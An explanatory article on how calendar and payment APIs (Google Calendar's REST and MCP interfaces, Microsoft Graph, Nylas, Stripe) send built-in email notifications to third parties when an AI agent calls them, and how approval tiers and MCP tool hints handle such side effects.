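# Notifications that services send to other people when an AI agent calls their APIs

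## How an ordinary API call ends up messaging other people

An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests through which one program can make an online service do something, such as create a calendar event or take a payment. Some of these requests also make the service send someone a message, usually by email, about what has changed. When the request's main purpose is something else, this message is called a built-in notification. Its recipients are third parties, meaning anyone the call reaches other than the user and the service. These notifications become a safety question when the calls are made by an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by choosing and running software functions. Somebody has to decide beforehand which calls the agent may make without asking, and the notifications are often not visible at that point.

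### From a calendar entry to an inbox

Suppose a user asks an agent to put a budget review in the calendar for Thursday at ten, with Dana as a guest. The agent has access to `create_event`, a tool that Google offers for its calendar. A tool is a function an agent can call, usually a thin layer over a service's API. The agent fills in four arguments:

```json
{
  "summary": "Budget review",
  "startTime": "2026-12-10T10:00:00",
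  "endTime": "2026-12-10T10:30:00",
  "attendees": [{ "email": "dana@example.com" }]
}
```

Google emails Dana even though nothing in the call mentions email. The tool accepts another argument, `notificationLevel`, which the agent left out. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* lists it as optional, with a default of ALL, which applies when the caller omits the argument.

Several pieces of software lie between the agent and Dana. The model produces the name of the tool and its arguments. A client, the program that runs the model and manages its connections, passes them to a server that offers the tool. Google's server follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which services offer tools to AI agents. The wrapper, the code between the agent and the API, then turns the arguments into a request that the API accepts. The calendar service stores the event, determines whom to notify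 and passes the message to the vendor's mail system. Meanwhile, a reply goes back to the model. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that governs this exchange, the reply carries content for the model to read and can flag an error, but the format does not require the server to list side effects.

A developer could read the code of a wrapper around Google's public calendar API and not realize that it can cause emails to be sent. The wrapper's central step is a single web request. Google's *Events* reference specifies that the request body contains the event, with the guests in a list called `attendees`. `sendUpdates`, which controls the email, is an optional query parameter outside the event, and the request is valid without it. The code contains no mail function because Google sends the email. The wrapper's developer may let the agent set `sendUpdates`,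 fix it at one value or leave it out. In the last two cases, the agent never learns that the choice existed. The effective setting, which governs the message, is the combined result of the agent's argument, the wrapper's default, the API's default and the account's settings.

The API's response also doesn't show whether an invitation went out. A successful request returns the event, with its title, times, link and guests. Each guest has a response status. Google recommends `needsAction` for new events, which in Dana's case means only that Dana has not answered. The output of Google's own MCP tool has no field for whether an invitation was sent either. A wrapper author could add one, but would have to infer its value from the `sendUpdates` setting in the request, and Google's documentation for that setting warns that some emails might still go out.

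Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, propose keeping two histories of an agent's work, one of what happened in the outside world and one of what the agent's software observed. They often discuss lost confirmations, such as a payment that goes through although no acknowledgment arrives. With Dana's invitation, the acknowledgment arrives and is accurate, but it covers only the event. They point out that nobody can verify whether an effect reached an outside observer if the interface exposes no evidence either way.

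### What counts as built-in

A message counts as one the agent chose to send if sending it is the main purpose of the call. An example is when the user asks the agent to write to Dana and the agent calls an email tool. Anyone supervising the agent can read the text of such a message before it goes out.

The definition also excludes automations that a customer has configured. A company might set up a message to its sales team for every new calendar event, and nobody could predict that from the calendar vendor's documentation. The term "push notifications" can mislead here. Google's *Push notifications* guide uses it for messages that the calendar service sends to a web address where a customer's own software listens, not for messages to people. If that software then emails people, the emails are part of the customer's automation.

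Notifications that a business turns on in a vendor's settings are harder to classify. Stripe, a payments company, emails receipts automatically once a business has enabled that option. Although the business chose to send them, these receipts are built-in notifications, because Stripe provides the setting and the message and delivers the email, and the API call is made to take a payment rather than to send a receipt.

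### Four triggers

Four things can set off a built-in notification:

- A named recipient: the call's own arguments include the person, as with Dana's address in `attendees`.
- A stored recipient: the service already holds the list, so moving a meeting can email its guests even though the call names none of them.
- Text in the content: a comment on GitHub, the code-hosting service, alerts a user if it contains @ followed by that person's username.
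- An account setting: a payment produces an emailed receipt because somebody once switched receipts on.

These mechanisms can also combine. According to GitHub's *About notifications*, mentioning someone subscribes them to the conversation, and people who opened the thread or commented on it are normally subscribed already. One comment can therefore notify both the user it mentions and the existing subscribers. Stripe's receipts depend on both an account setting and stored data. According to Stripe's *Receipts and paid invoices*, Stripe uses the email address on the payment if there is one and otherwise the address in the customer's record, so a call that charges an existing customer need not contain an address.

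The recipient set is everyone a call would notify, and how hard it is to find depends on the trigger. Dana's address is in the call's arguments, where any program can check it. To find stored recipients, the agent or its wrapper must first read the event or thread. This matters for calendars because the event update tool in Google's *MCP Tools Reference* also defaults to ALL. Finding mentions requires scanning the text. Account settings must be looked up separately, because they aren't in the call and may not be in the record it changes. GitHub's warning is a sentence in its description of the comment request, "This endpoint triggers notifications", which is copied in AprovanLabs' *Create an issue comment*. A developer may read that sentence, but a program that inspects only the arguments will not find it.

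### Why a delivered message differs from an edited record

If the agent put the review on the wrong day, it can correct the calendar by moving the event, but this doesn't undo the first email. Dana has already read it and may have rearranged her Thursday or told a colleague about the meeting.

Stripe documents the same difference for receipts. When an eligible nonprofit changes its legal name, receipts that it opens in its dashboard show the new name, even for old payments, but receipts that Stripe has already emailed keep the old name.

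Researchers disagree about what to call this. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) defines an effect as irreversible if the software running the agent cannot by itself restore the prior state of the affected world, and gives sending an email as its first example. *Task-State Governance* (2026) has a middle category, "compensatable", for lasting external effects that a later action can counterbalance, such as a cancellation message after an erroneous notification. Both descriptions fit Dana's invitation. How much a correction repairs depends on what the first message disclosed and what its reader did next. A second email will probably repair a wrong meeting time well enough, but it would do little if the event's title had revealed a planned dismissal.

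Trofimov and Novikov use the term "phantom compensation" for cases where the reader has already reacted to a message. For example, a supplier acts on an offer and the agent then withdraws it, but the withdrawal doesn't undo what the supplier did. They also describe an agent that sends invitations naming a meeting room while another branch of the same work releases the room. Deleting the reservation is easy, but the guests still have invitations with the wrong room.

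*Atomix* (2026) compares letting effects happen and compensating afterwards with holding them at a gate until the workflow is ready to commit. The test workflow included a message to a real mail or webhook receiver and was aborted for five different reasons, with 100 trials for each. Compensating afterwards leaked messages under four of the five, while the gate leaked none. The gate depends on correct labels, and in a variant that misclassified effects, it never fired and the leak rate was 60%. A calendar call that sends a notification could easily be mislabeled, because it looks like an edit to a record.

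### Consequence classes and approval tiers

A consequence class is a label for how serious and how reversible a call's effects are. An approval tier is the rule for handling calls in that class: run freely, run and log, ask a person first, or refuse. Tiers are a matter of policy, so two companies can agree that a call emails outsiders and still differ on whether the agent must ask. Products already offer such tiers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts 15 production systems that can pause an agent for a human decision. One of them, the coding tool Cursor, gives administrators four options: allow, warn, require a further check, or deny.

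*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) presents one of the more detailed schemes, with five classes from R0 to R4. Reading data is typically R0. A call belongs in R1 only if the prior state can be restored exactly, which requires a full record of that state, the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outside party who has seen, received or acted on the change. R2 allows a limited difference from the prior state that the user accepts. R4 covers intended delivery of content to outsiders, as well as calls that the classifier does not recognise. By default, the scheme's gate asks a person about calls in R2 and above and leaves R0 and R1 to the client's existing rules.

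Under the third condition for R1, an event that has emailed its guests should not qualify. Yet the scheme currently classes a change with an incidental notification by how recoverable the change itself is. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that a reviewer who counts every possible notification may choose a higher class. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) does take notifications into account in its risk tiers, which are research labels and not a security standard. It treats a private calendar event as a reversible, low-impact change, but places rescheduling a meeting with `notify_attendees=True` one tier higher, among externally visible changes. It assigns a tier to each call together with its arguments, because the same tool can do both harmless and consequential things.

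This second approach fits Dana's case better, but it works only when the call includes the argument. The agent in the example supplied no notification argument, so the class of its call depended on a default stored elsewhere.

Asking a person about everything would avoid the problem but interrupt them often. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs through their gate, it would have prompted the user 1,904 times. A prompt also doesn't guarantee an informed answer. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients show a tool's inputs to the user before the call, and for the budget review those inputs are a title, two times and Dana's address. A user could approve them without realising that an email would follow.

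### The four MCP hints

Clients need some basis for deciding when to ask, and MCP gives servers a small standard vocabulary for the purpose. A server may attach four yes-or-no annotations, called hints, to each tool. The Model Context Protocol schema defines them as follows:

| Hint | What it asks | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unmodified? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | May its changes be destructive, as opposed to purely additive? | Yes |
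| `idempotentHint` | Does repeating a call with the same arguments have no additional effect? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | May it interact with an open world of external entities, as a web search does? | Yes |

The destructive and idempotent hints apply only to tools that are not read-only. The defaults are deliberately cautious. If a server provides no hints, the client should assume that the tool changes things, may be destructive, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside a closed system. The Model Context Protocol maintainers say, for example, that a client might skip its confirmation dialog for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one. Clients must treat hints from untrusted servers as untrusted, and people still disagree about how useful hints are even from trusted servers.

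None of the four hints indicates whether a call will notify someone. Creating the budget review destroys nothing, so the call is fairly described as "not destructive" even though it emails Dana. Creating it twice would make two events and, by default, send two invitations. The idempotent hint covers that repetition but not the first email. The open-world hint comes closest, but its standard example is web search, which doesn't message anyone. Google sets all four hints to false for `create_event`, so a tool that emails every guest by default is labeled closed-world. The hints are also part of the tool's definition, so they stay the same whether the agent sets `notificationLevel` to NONE or to ALL.

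## Google Calendar invitations and their two opposite defaults

Programs can use Google Calendar through two interfaces, which have opposite defaults for emailing guests. If an agent omits the notification setting, the result depends on which interface its developer connected. The older one is the public Calendar API, a REST interface, which means that programs create, change and delete records with ordinary web requests. By default, it doesn't email guests when it creates an event. The newer one, Google's own MCP server, emails all guests by default, which is why Dana got an email about the budget review when the agent left out `notificationLevel`.

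### The same meeting through both interfaces

Through the REST API, the budget review looks like this:

```
POST /calendar/v3/calendars/primary/events

{
  "summary": "Budget review",
  "start": { "dateTime": "2026-12-10T10:00:00-05:00" },
  "end": { "dateTime": "2026-12-10T10:30:00-05:00" },
  "attendees": [{ "email": "dana@example.com" }]
}
```

This request is the same as the one the agent sent through `create_event`, except for the field names and the time zone offset. According to Google's developer guide *Create events*, the event appears on the guests' primary Google calendars, and guests receive an email if the request sets `sendUpdates` to `all` or `externalOnly`. This request sets neither value, so if Dana uses Google Calendar, the meeting shows up there but no email should arrive. The MCP call creates the same entry and also sends the email.

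| Notification setting | REST `sendUpdates` | MCP `notificationLevel` |
|---|---|---|
| Email every guest | `all` | `ALL` |
| Email external guests only | `externalOnly` | `EXTERNAL_ONLY` |
| Email nobody | `none` | `NONE` |
| Left out when creating an event | No email | Email to every guest |
| Left out when changing an event | No stated default | Email to every guest |

In the REST API, the middle value, `externalOnly`, selects guests who don't use Google Calendar, wherever they work. A colleague who uses Outlook therefore gets the email and a customer who uses Google Calendar doesn't, which is the opposite of what a developer would expect if they took "external" to mean "outside the company". The MCP reference describes `EXTERNAL_ONLY` only as "External attendees only", which could mean either.

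Google's documentation of the defaults is also imprecise. For new events, it gives the default of `sendUpdates` as "false", which isn't one of the three values the parameter accepts. The word probably comes from `sendNotifications`, the yes-or-no parameter that `sendUpdates` replaced, and presumably means `none`. For changes to an existing event, Google states a default only for the old parameter, again false. The MCP reference lists the default of `notificationLevel` as ALL, but the permitted values also include an unspecified level, labeled as the default, whose effect "depends on the action". The two statements are compatible if the server treats "unspecified" as ALL for both creating and updating events. Developers can be certain of the behavior only if they set the value explicitly.

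Many developers will never have thought about `sendUpdates`. The guide shows how to create an event with two guests in seven programming languages, and none of the samples sets `sendUpdates`, so code copied from them doesn't email the guests. Later in the guide, a sample that adds a video call to an existing meeting sets `sendUpdates` to `all`, so code copied from it emails every guest.

### Why Google added the setting in 2018

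Google introduced `sendUpdates` on 2 October 2018. In its release notes, Google described it as a more flexible way to notify guests that let callers notify everyone, only guests on other calendar systems, or no one, "for example, during a migration". The aim was to keep guests on other systems up to date without sending Google Calendar users too many unnecessary emails.

The reason is that some other calendar systems did not update an entry without an email, so their users had been looking at outdated details. Google (2018) announced in the same month that Calendar would now always email guests on other systems when somebody created, updated or deleted an event. Calendar asks people who create or change an event whether to notify the guests. After the change, the "Don't send" answer applied only to guests on Google Calendar, whose entries stay current either way.

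For a guest on another system, the email both announces the meeting and adds it to the guest's calendar. Clicking "Don't send" in the browser has roughly the same effect as `externalOnly`. The API's `none` goes further than that browser option.

This history gives some reason for each default. Programs that use the REST API include migration and synchronization tools, which may write years of old meetings in one night, and attendees don't want an invitation to each one. An assistant connected through MCP more often acts for a person who has just asked for a meeting and presumably wants the other attendees to know about it. But `update_event` also defaults to ALL, even when the assistant is only correcting a typo in the description. Google's references don't explain why the two interfaces differ.

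### What `none` leaves in place and what it can break

When `sendUpdates` is set to `none`, the event still appears on the calendars of guests who use Google Calendar, with its title, time and description. By default, guests can also see who else is invited. *Create events* gives the example of a recruiting app that creates separate events for the candidate and the interviewer so that the candidate doesn't learn who the interviewer is. If an agent put both people on one event, suppressing the email would not hide the interviewer's name.

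Google might still send some emails when the value is `none`. It doesn't specify which ones or under what conditions, so a wrapper can make a message less likely but can't rule one out.

Suppressing notifications can also cause problems. Google's *Enum EventsResource.InsertRequest.SendUpdatesEnum*, part of the documentation for one of its client libraries, warns that `none` can have "significant adverse effects", including events that don't sync to external calendars and events that some users lose. Google suggests a separate import method for migrations. Its older entry about changing events, *Enum EventsResource.PatchRequest.SendUpdatesEnum*, reserved `none` for migrations.

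The 2018 announcement helps explain the warning. If the email carries the event to a guest on another system, suppressing it can keep the event from arriving. Suppose Dana uses such a system and the agent creates the review with `none`. The user's calendar shows Dana as a guest who hasn't answered, but Dana may have no entry and no message. If Dana did receive the original invitation and the agent later changes the time with `none`, Dana's calendar may still show the old time, and Dana may turn up then.

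A developer could easily miss this warning, because the web reference for creating events describes `none` only as "No notifications are sent", and the MCP reference describes `NONE` only as "No notifications". An agent that reads only the tool's definition would reasonably take `NONE` to be the cautious choice. It mostly is for guests on Google Calendar, since their entries update anyway. For other guests, `EXTERNAL_ONLY` is more cautious, if it means the same thing in the MCP server as in the REST API.

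### Guests who appear nowhere in the call

If the user later wants the budget review at three o'clock, the agent can send this to `update_event`:

```json
{
  "eventId": "event123",
  "startTime": "2026-12-10T15:00:00"
}
```

An update requires only the event ID. According to Google, the server leaves any field the caller doesn't set unchanged, and changing only the start time keeps the meeting the same length. The guest list is stored with the event, so it also stays the same. If the caller omits `notificationLevel`, it defaults to ALL, which notifies everyone on that list. A filter that searches the call's arguments for email addresses finds none and might classify the call as a private edit.

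The April 2026 version of Google's *MCP Reference* contains an equally short example. The sample call renames an event to "Meeting with Jane and John" and passes only an ID and the new title, neither of which shows how many guests the event has.

The user may not know who is on the guest list either. In the REST API, guests can invite other people by default, so the list may have grown since the user last looked at it. An agent that moves a meeting the user remembers as being only with Dana may email Dana's whole team.

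A wrapper that reads the event first to find the recipients can still get a misleading result. The REST API's optional `maxAttendees` parameter limits how many guests a response includes. If the event has more guests than the limit, the response includes only the participant whose calendar the program is using, not a shortened list. Setting a low limit to keep responses small could therefore make a large meeting appear to have no other guests. The guest list can also change between the check and the update.

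`update_event` can also remove guests from an event. The MCP reference defines ALL as "All attendees" but doesn't specify whether that includes guests removed by the same call. This matters to a user who wants to remove someone without notifying them.

### Deletions and cancellations

Deleting an event through the REST API, like changing one, requires only a calendar and an event ID. `sendUpdates` takes the same three values. Google states no default for it for deletions, though the old `sendNotifications` defaults to false, and the code samples in four languages omit both. A successful deletion returns an empty response, and Google guarantees only the ID of a deleted event, so a wrapper that records who was invited should read the guest list first. The organizer's calendar keeps the event's details so that the organizer can restore it.

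A program that watches for deletions can also miss events whose `status` field is set to `cancelled` through the REST API. Google equates this with deletion, but it looks like an edit in the log. In the MCP server, the word "cancel" is ambiguous. In the April 2026 version of its reference, Google directs requests to cancel or decline an event to `respond_to_event`, which guests use to accept or refuse invitations, and requests to remove an event to `delete_event`. An organizer who tells the agent to cancel Thursday's review wants the meeting called off for everyone, but an agent that follows the description literally may only mark the organizer as not attending.

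Developers have reported different results with deletions. In *Anyone successfully used Calendar.Events.patch() ?*, a thread Vanhulst (2020) started about Google's scripting platform, another developer reported that guests received no notice when a script deleted an event. That developer had filed a bug report, and Google had accepted it but not yet fixed the problem. The behavior fits a default of not sending, so it may have been a design choice that surprised people. The same developer complained that Calendar emails everyone about manual changes even when the user chooses not to send updates. The 2018 rule would explain part of that, since guests on other systems get an email regardless.

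Other users have the opposite complaint. People who synchronize a customer database with Google Calendar report that cleaning up the calendar or running a synchronization sent guests update and cancellation emails about meetings that took place weeks or even years ago. These reports don't establish which setting each request used, so they are weak evidence against the documented REST default, but they do suggest that Google Calendar sends emails even about old meetings. An agent that sends notifications by default could cause the same problem on a larger scale. A request to "clear out last year's events" sounds like routine cleanup, but it could send a cancellation email to every guest of those events.

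### What a client would conclude from Google's hints

Google's hints for `update_event` match those for `create_event`, which are all false, except that Google marks `update_event` as idempotent.

Suppose a client asks a person before it runs any tool marked as destructive or open-world, runs other tools without asking, and retries idempotent ones after a network failure. It would create and move the budget review without asking, and it would retry the move if it got no reply. Each of these calls can email people outside the user's company. The client would have been more careful without any hints, because MCP's defaults are cautious.

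The "not open-world" label is the hardest to defend for `create_event`. According to Google's reference, a closed-world tool, such as a memory tool, interacts only with internal entities. `create_event` accepts any email address as a guest, and by default a message goes to that address, which weakens the argument that a calendar is a closed system with a known list of guests.

The label "not destructive" doesn't fit `update_event`, even ignoring email. Google defines a tool with that label as one that can perform only additive actions, but `update_event` can remove guests and attachments, overwrite the title and description, and replace all existing reminders. Its input doesn't require the old values, so a client can reverse a change only if it saved them beforehand.

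The idempotent label means that repeating a call has no additional effect on the tool's "environment", so whether the label is accurate may depend on whether the repeated call sends another email. Suppose Google's server moves the meeting to three o'clock and emails the guests, but the connection drops before the reply reaches the client, which then repeats the call. The calendar entry stays the same because the meeting is already at three. But if the guests receive a second email, the repeated call had an additional effect, unless "environment" means only the calendar.

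Google doesn't document whether the second email goes out. Its REST reference describes update notices as being about changes, such as a new title, so Google could skip the notice when nothing has changed. A developer could find out by creating a test event with one guest on Google Calendar and one on another system, sending the same update twice with `ALL`, and counting the messages in both inboxes. Until somebody has tested this, a client shouldn't treat the label as permission to repeat a call that notifies people.

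Even if Calendar skips notices for updates that change nothing, a retry might still change something. Suppose the first call moves a meeting to three, and the user moves it to four before the client tries again. The retry then moves it back to three, and Calendar sends another notice. Similarly, repeating a call that adds a guest could invite that person again after the organizer has removed them.

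Google correctly labels `create_event` as unsafe to repeat blindly, but the tool offers no good way to retry. In the REST API, a caller can choose the event's ID in advance. *Create events* recommends this to prevent duplicates when an operation fails after Calendar has already carried it out, although the API reference says Google can't guarantee that it will detect a repeated ID when the event is created. `create_event` has no field for an ID, so after a lost reply the client has to search the calendar for the meeting before trying again.

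### Wrappers that drop or reverse the default

Most of these differences apply only when the agent can set Google's parameter. Often it can't, because the wrapper offers a different parameter or none. The table shows what happens when an agent accesses the same calendar in several ways.

| Route | Setting the agent can use | If the agent leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| REST API, create | `sendUpdates` | No email |
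| Google's MCP server, create or update | `notificationLevel` | Email to every guest |
| Nylas, update | `notify_participants` | Email to every guest |
| Power Automate connector, update | None | No email |
| Open-source Workspace MCP server, delete | None | Depends on the wrapper's code |

The last row refers to a popular kind of tool, an MCP server that a volunteer built on Google's APIs. Glama's *delete_event*, an entry in a directory of such servers, lists the user's address, the event ID and the calendar ID as the inputs an agent can supply. The tool returns a confirmation that the deletion succeeded. Its description doesn't mention guests, and none of the inputs lets the agent suppress a cancellation notice or make sure that one is sent.

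A wrapper that always leaves notifications off causes a different problem. Users of Microsoft's automation service Power Automate found that when its Google Calendar connector added a guest to an event, the guest received no email. The connector relied on Google's default and didn't let users change it, so those who wanted the email sent asked for access to `sendUpdates`.

Nylas, a company that offers developers one interface to several calendar systems, reverses the default. Qodex's *Update an Event*, a copy of the Nylas reference, lists true as the default for `notify_participants`. According to an answer in the Nylas forum thread *Understanding `notify_participants` in the Calendar and Events API*, Nylas converts true to `sendUpdates=all` for Google and false to `sendUpdates=none`. (With Microsoft calendars, false produces an error.) A developer who replaces direct REST calls with Nylas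 can therefore turn a silent update into one that emails every guest, without setting any notification parameter.

The translation also loses `externalOnly`, so a Nylas customer must either email everyone or risk the lost events that Google warns about. One customer in the thread wanted to notify only some guests, and learned that the parameter is a yes or no for the whole event.

The `sendUpdates` parameter applies to a single request. Google doesn't store it with the event, so each new call uses the default unless it sets the parameter again. If a wrapper passes `none` when it creates a meeting but omits it on the next update, it suppresses only the first message. Some developers expect the setting to last. In the 2020 thread, Vanhulst tried to set it to `all` on an event so that guests added later by another function would get an invitation.

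### The move to Google's server and its "self-mode" toolset

Many agents will soon have to switch from the interface that doesn't send notifications by default to the one that does. Google released its Calendar MCP server as a preview on 22 April 2026. *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026) reports that Google made it and seven related servers generally available on 24 November. Google also added a clause to its API terms requiring any AI agent, or any tool driven by one, to use these servers to reach Calendar and the rest of Google Workspace from 1 February 2027. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reported a backlash from business customers and developers, who complained that the new controls could make agents harder to build.

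A developer who translates old code literally, replacing each REST request with the matching MCP call field by field, will find no notification setting to carry over. The agent will then do the same work as before but start emailing guests.

The new servers also differ in what they let an agent send. Smith points out that the Gmail server can write drafts but can't send, reply or forward, because Google keeps those tools for selected partners. The Calendar server lets an agent invite any address and write the event's title and description, so an agent connected to both servers can still email people through invitations.

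Apart from the hints, Google has a safeguard in the server itself. Google's *Configure the Calendar MCP server* explains that the server can pause a call before a sensitive action and have the client show the user an approval form, a mechanism that MCP calls form elicitation. Google's examples of sensitive actions include "modifying shared calendar events" and sending emails, so the guide treats `update_event` as more sensitive than its hints indicate. Creating an event with guests isn't among the examples, and the guide doesn't specify whether setting `notificationLevel` to `NONE` makes approval unnecessary.

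For clients that can't display these forms, Google provides a second address, `/mcp/v1self`, with what its *MCP Reference* calls the "self-mode toolset". Google defines this toolset by approvals, although the name suggests a limit to the user's own calendar. It exposes only the tools and results that work without a form under Google's default policy. Particular calls may still need approval, depending on the policy and on what they touch. A developer can check the server's list of tools for `update_event`, but the list won't show whether a particular update, such as one to an event with twenty guests, will go through.

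Agents that run unattended face the same restriction. A company can let a service account, an identity for a program rather than a person, act on behalf of its staff. The server still returns approval forms for sensitive calls, and nobody is there to answer them, so the agent can complete only actions that don't need approval.

Google advises companies to keep their own permission rules active, but lets them reduce their client's confirmation prompts on the main address so that users aren't asked twice. A company that does so relies on Google's server to ask for confirmation when a calendar change needs it. It should first check that the server does this for a new event with outside guests.

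## Outlook invitations that the API cannot turn off

Google's two calendar interfaces have opposite defaults, but both let the caller decide whether guests get an email. Microsoft Graph, the API for Outlook calendars, doesn't offer that choice. If an event has attendees, Microsoft's server sends them invitations.

### The budget review in Graph

To put the same meeting in an Outlook calendar, an agent's wrapper would send this:

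```
POST /me/events

{
  "subject": "Budget review",
  "start": { "dateTime": "2026-12-10T10:00:00", "timeZone": "Eastern Standard Time" },
  "end": { "dateTime": "2026-12-10T10:30:00", "timeZone": "Eastern Standard Time" },
  "attendees": [
    { "emailAddress": { "address": "dana@example.com" }, "type": "required" }
  ]
}
```

According to Microsoft, the server then sends invitations to all the attendees. The request body is just the event, and there is no counterpart to Google's `sendUpdates`, so the wrapper's developer has no default to look up and no setting to expose. By default, Dana can propose a different time, which the user may then have to negotiate.

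The event's `hideAttendees` property keeps guests from seeing each other's names, but they still get invitations. Jawahar, in *How to stop default mail triggers when creating an calendar events*, tried turning off the online meeting option, but the emails still went out.

Graph does handle retries better than Google's `create_event`, which has no field for an ID. A caller can attach a `transactionId` to a new event, and Microsoft's example uses it to reduce unnecessary retries on the server. If the reply is lost and the client repeats the request with the same ID, it is less likely to create a second meeting and invite Dana twice.

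### What Microsoft has told developers

Developers have been asking for a way to turn the emails off since at least 7 May 2021, when Nicolas760 (2021) filed the feature request *Ability to update or create an event without sending a notification email*. Nicolas760's company synchronized its own software with Outlook, and attendees got an email each time Graph created or updated an event. The company wanted to skip the email for past events and for attendees it had already told another way. The request was still marked "New" in December 2025.

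The problem forced one developer who commented on Nicolas760's request to remove attendees from an integration before releasing it. Another needed to switch off notifications when importing calendars, which Google allows, and was reluctant to integrate Microsoft until it added the same option.

Microsoft's support staff have confirmed at least twice that Graph can't create a meeting without sending invitations. An employee told Hari (2023) this in August 2023, in *Disable the invitation mail to the participants while create a event*, and the answer to Jawahar called it a "known limitation".

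Marcelo Prolo, another developer, described the worst case in a January 2024 reply to Hari's question. In his hypothetical example, an administrator connects Outlook to a company's customer database, which holds thousands of appointments. The first synchronization copies every appointment, and every participant, including customers and sales prospects, receives invitations to meetings that have already taken place. Jawahar reported an actual case on a smaller scale, in which employees received new invitations to past events.

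An agent could cause this while following a reasonable instruction, such as "copy our appointments into Outlook". Each call would create one event and return a success code, with no indication that customers were getting email.

### Workarounds that only delay the message

Microsoft's staff suggested two workarounds. The first is to create the event without attendees, which sends no invitations, and then add the attendees. According to the answer to Jawahar, adding them might still send notifications. Nicolas760 reports that updates do send them, so this workaround only delays the invitation.

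The delay still lets the agent correct or delete the budget review without Dana noticing, because the event is only in the user's own calendar until the second call. A wrapper could let the agent create events without guests freely, but ask the user before the agent adds a guest. A filter that checks only new events would miss the invitation, because Outlook sends it when the agent updates the event.

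The second suggestion is to create the meeting in a channel, which is a shared space for a group in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat product. According to Microsoft's staff, this should not send invitations to the channel's members. This avoids the message instead of delaying it, but everyone in the channel can find the meeting, including people the user didn't mean to invite. A channel meeting wouldn't help with Prolo's customers, who generally don't belong to the company's channels.

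A third option is to leave the attendees out for good and write their names in the event's description. This reliably prevents invitations and suits old appointments that a company only wants to keep as a record. It doesn't work for Thursday's review, because Dana would receive neither a message nor a calendar entry.

Deleting the events afterwards can send even more emails. In *Deleting Outlook events sends a lot of emails*, a developer describes an app that publishes itineraries made up of many calendar events. When a user withdrew an itinerary that wasn't ready, the attendees received many cancellation emails. If an agent deleted events to clean up after Prolo's synchronization, customers could get a cancellation for each mistaken invitation.

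### The older interface that could stay silent

Exchange Web Services (EWS), the interface that Graph is replacing, can create events without emailing anyone. One developer who commented on Nicolas760's request found it "baffling" that EWS supports this and Graph doesn't. Nylas, which offers one interface to several calendar systems, lists EWS among the connections that let it save an event without notifying anyone.

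EWS is now close to its end in Exchange Online, the hosted service behind Microsoft 365 mailboxes and calendars. Microsoft's *Exchange Online EWS, Your Time is Almost Up* (2026) set out the plan in February:

- From 1 October 2026, Microsoft turns EWS off for each customer unless an administrator has chosen to keep it for a list of approved applications.
- Administrators can turn it back on temporarily.
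- On 1 April 2027, Microsoft shuts it down permanently, with no exceptions.

In the first step, Microsoft has been blocking EWS since 1 October for customers without an exception, Carius reports in *EWS Einstellung im M365 Admin Center*. For customers who had kept EWS on without listing any applications, Microsoft compiled a list on 8 and 9 October from the applications that had used EWS in the previous 60 days, according to CloudM's *Microsoft 365 EWS retirement keeping your migrations running*. A newly built agent wouldn't be on such a list, so an administrator would have to add it, and it could then use EWS for less than four months.

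Microsoft's dates don't quite match. Its September notice, *Review and configure EWSAllowedAppIDs before Exchange Web Services access changes*, gives late June 2027 as the expected end of the rollout of the approved lists, nearly three months after the shutdown. On 23 October, Redmond (2026) still expected the shutdown on 1 April 2027, in *Exchange Web Services Enters the Final Mile*. A developer should plan for 1 April. Companies that run their own Exchange servers can keep using EWS on them.

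Microsoft says Graph has nearly all the features that most EWS applications need. Microsoft's *Deprecation of EWS Exchange Online* lists the main remaining gaps, such as archives and the import and export of public folders. As of December 2025, silent invitations weren't on the list, so Microsoft did not appear to be planning to add them.

Microsoft encourages customers to use AI tools to convert EWS code that must move to Graph, but Graph has no equivalent for the EWS instruction to send nothing. If a tool replaces each EWS operation with its Graph equivalent and drops that instruction, the converted program will do the same work as before but email the attendees. Google's move to its MCP server carries a similar risk, but a developer can fix the problem there by setting `notificationLevel`, whereas with Graph the developer has to change what the program does.

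Graph doesn't appear to have gained an option to suppress invitation emails in 2026. Microsoft's reference for creating an event in a specific calendar didn't include one in April, and in late November Nylas still documented that Microsoft accounts reject requests to skip the email. The Nylas evidence is indirect, but the company would have a commercial reason to support such an option if it existed. It is unclear whether Microsoft's own MCP calendar tools offer one. A tool that only passes requests to Graph could suppress an invitation only by leaving out the attendees, so a parameter described as suppressing invitations would need testing before anyone relied on it.

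### One Nylas setting with several meanings

The Nylas parameter `notify_participants`, which defaults to true, covers creating, changing and deleting events. What happens when an agent sets it to false depends on the user's account, according to Nylas' *Using the Events API* in late November 2026:

| Account | Result of `notify_participants=false` |
|---|---|
| Google | Saves the change without emailing participants |
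| Exchange through EWS | Saves the change without emailing participants |
| Microsoft through Graph | Rejects the request with a 400 error |
| iCloud | Ignores the setting and sends the emails |

If a company moves its mailboxes from its own Exchange server to Microsoft 365, a request that used to work silently could therefore fail.

Nylas's other pages give conflicting accounts of how Microsoft handles `notify_participants`. As of June 2026, *Create an event* stated that Microsoft ignores the parameter and always sends emails. At about the same time, *How to create Microsoft calendar events* stated that setting it to false puts the event only on the organizer's calendar, and participants get neither an email nor an entry. Forum answers from late 2025 also conflict. One in *Understanding `notify_participants` in the Calendar and Events API* describes the error, while a support engineer in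 *Event - Send RSVP endpoint issues 2 emails* quotes the sentence about Microsoft ignoring the parameter.

The error is the most likely of the three accounts because it appears in the most recent documentation, and the developer who started the first forum thread had already learned from the API that Microsoft doesn't support `false`. The third account could be true only if Nylas removed the participants before calling Graph.

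The difference matters for an approval gate, the code that decides whether a call may run without a person's approval. If Microsoft accounts reject the request, Dana gets no email and the agent learns that something is wrong. If they ignore the setting, Dana gets an email even though the log shows that the agent asked for none. A gate that lets calls through whenever `notify_participants` is false would then be wrong for every Outlook user, as it already is for iCloud users.

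An agent that receives this error will probably try to fix the request, and the simplest fix is to remove the argument that caused the error. The default of true then applies, and the second call invites everyone. The gate has to assess that call as a new one, not as a retry of one it has already allowed.

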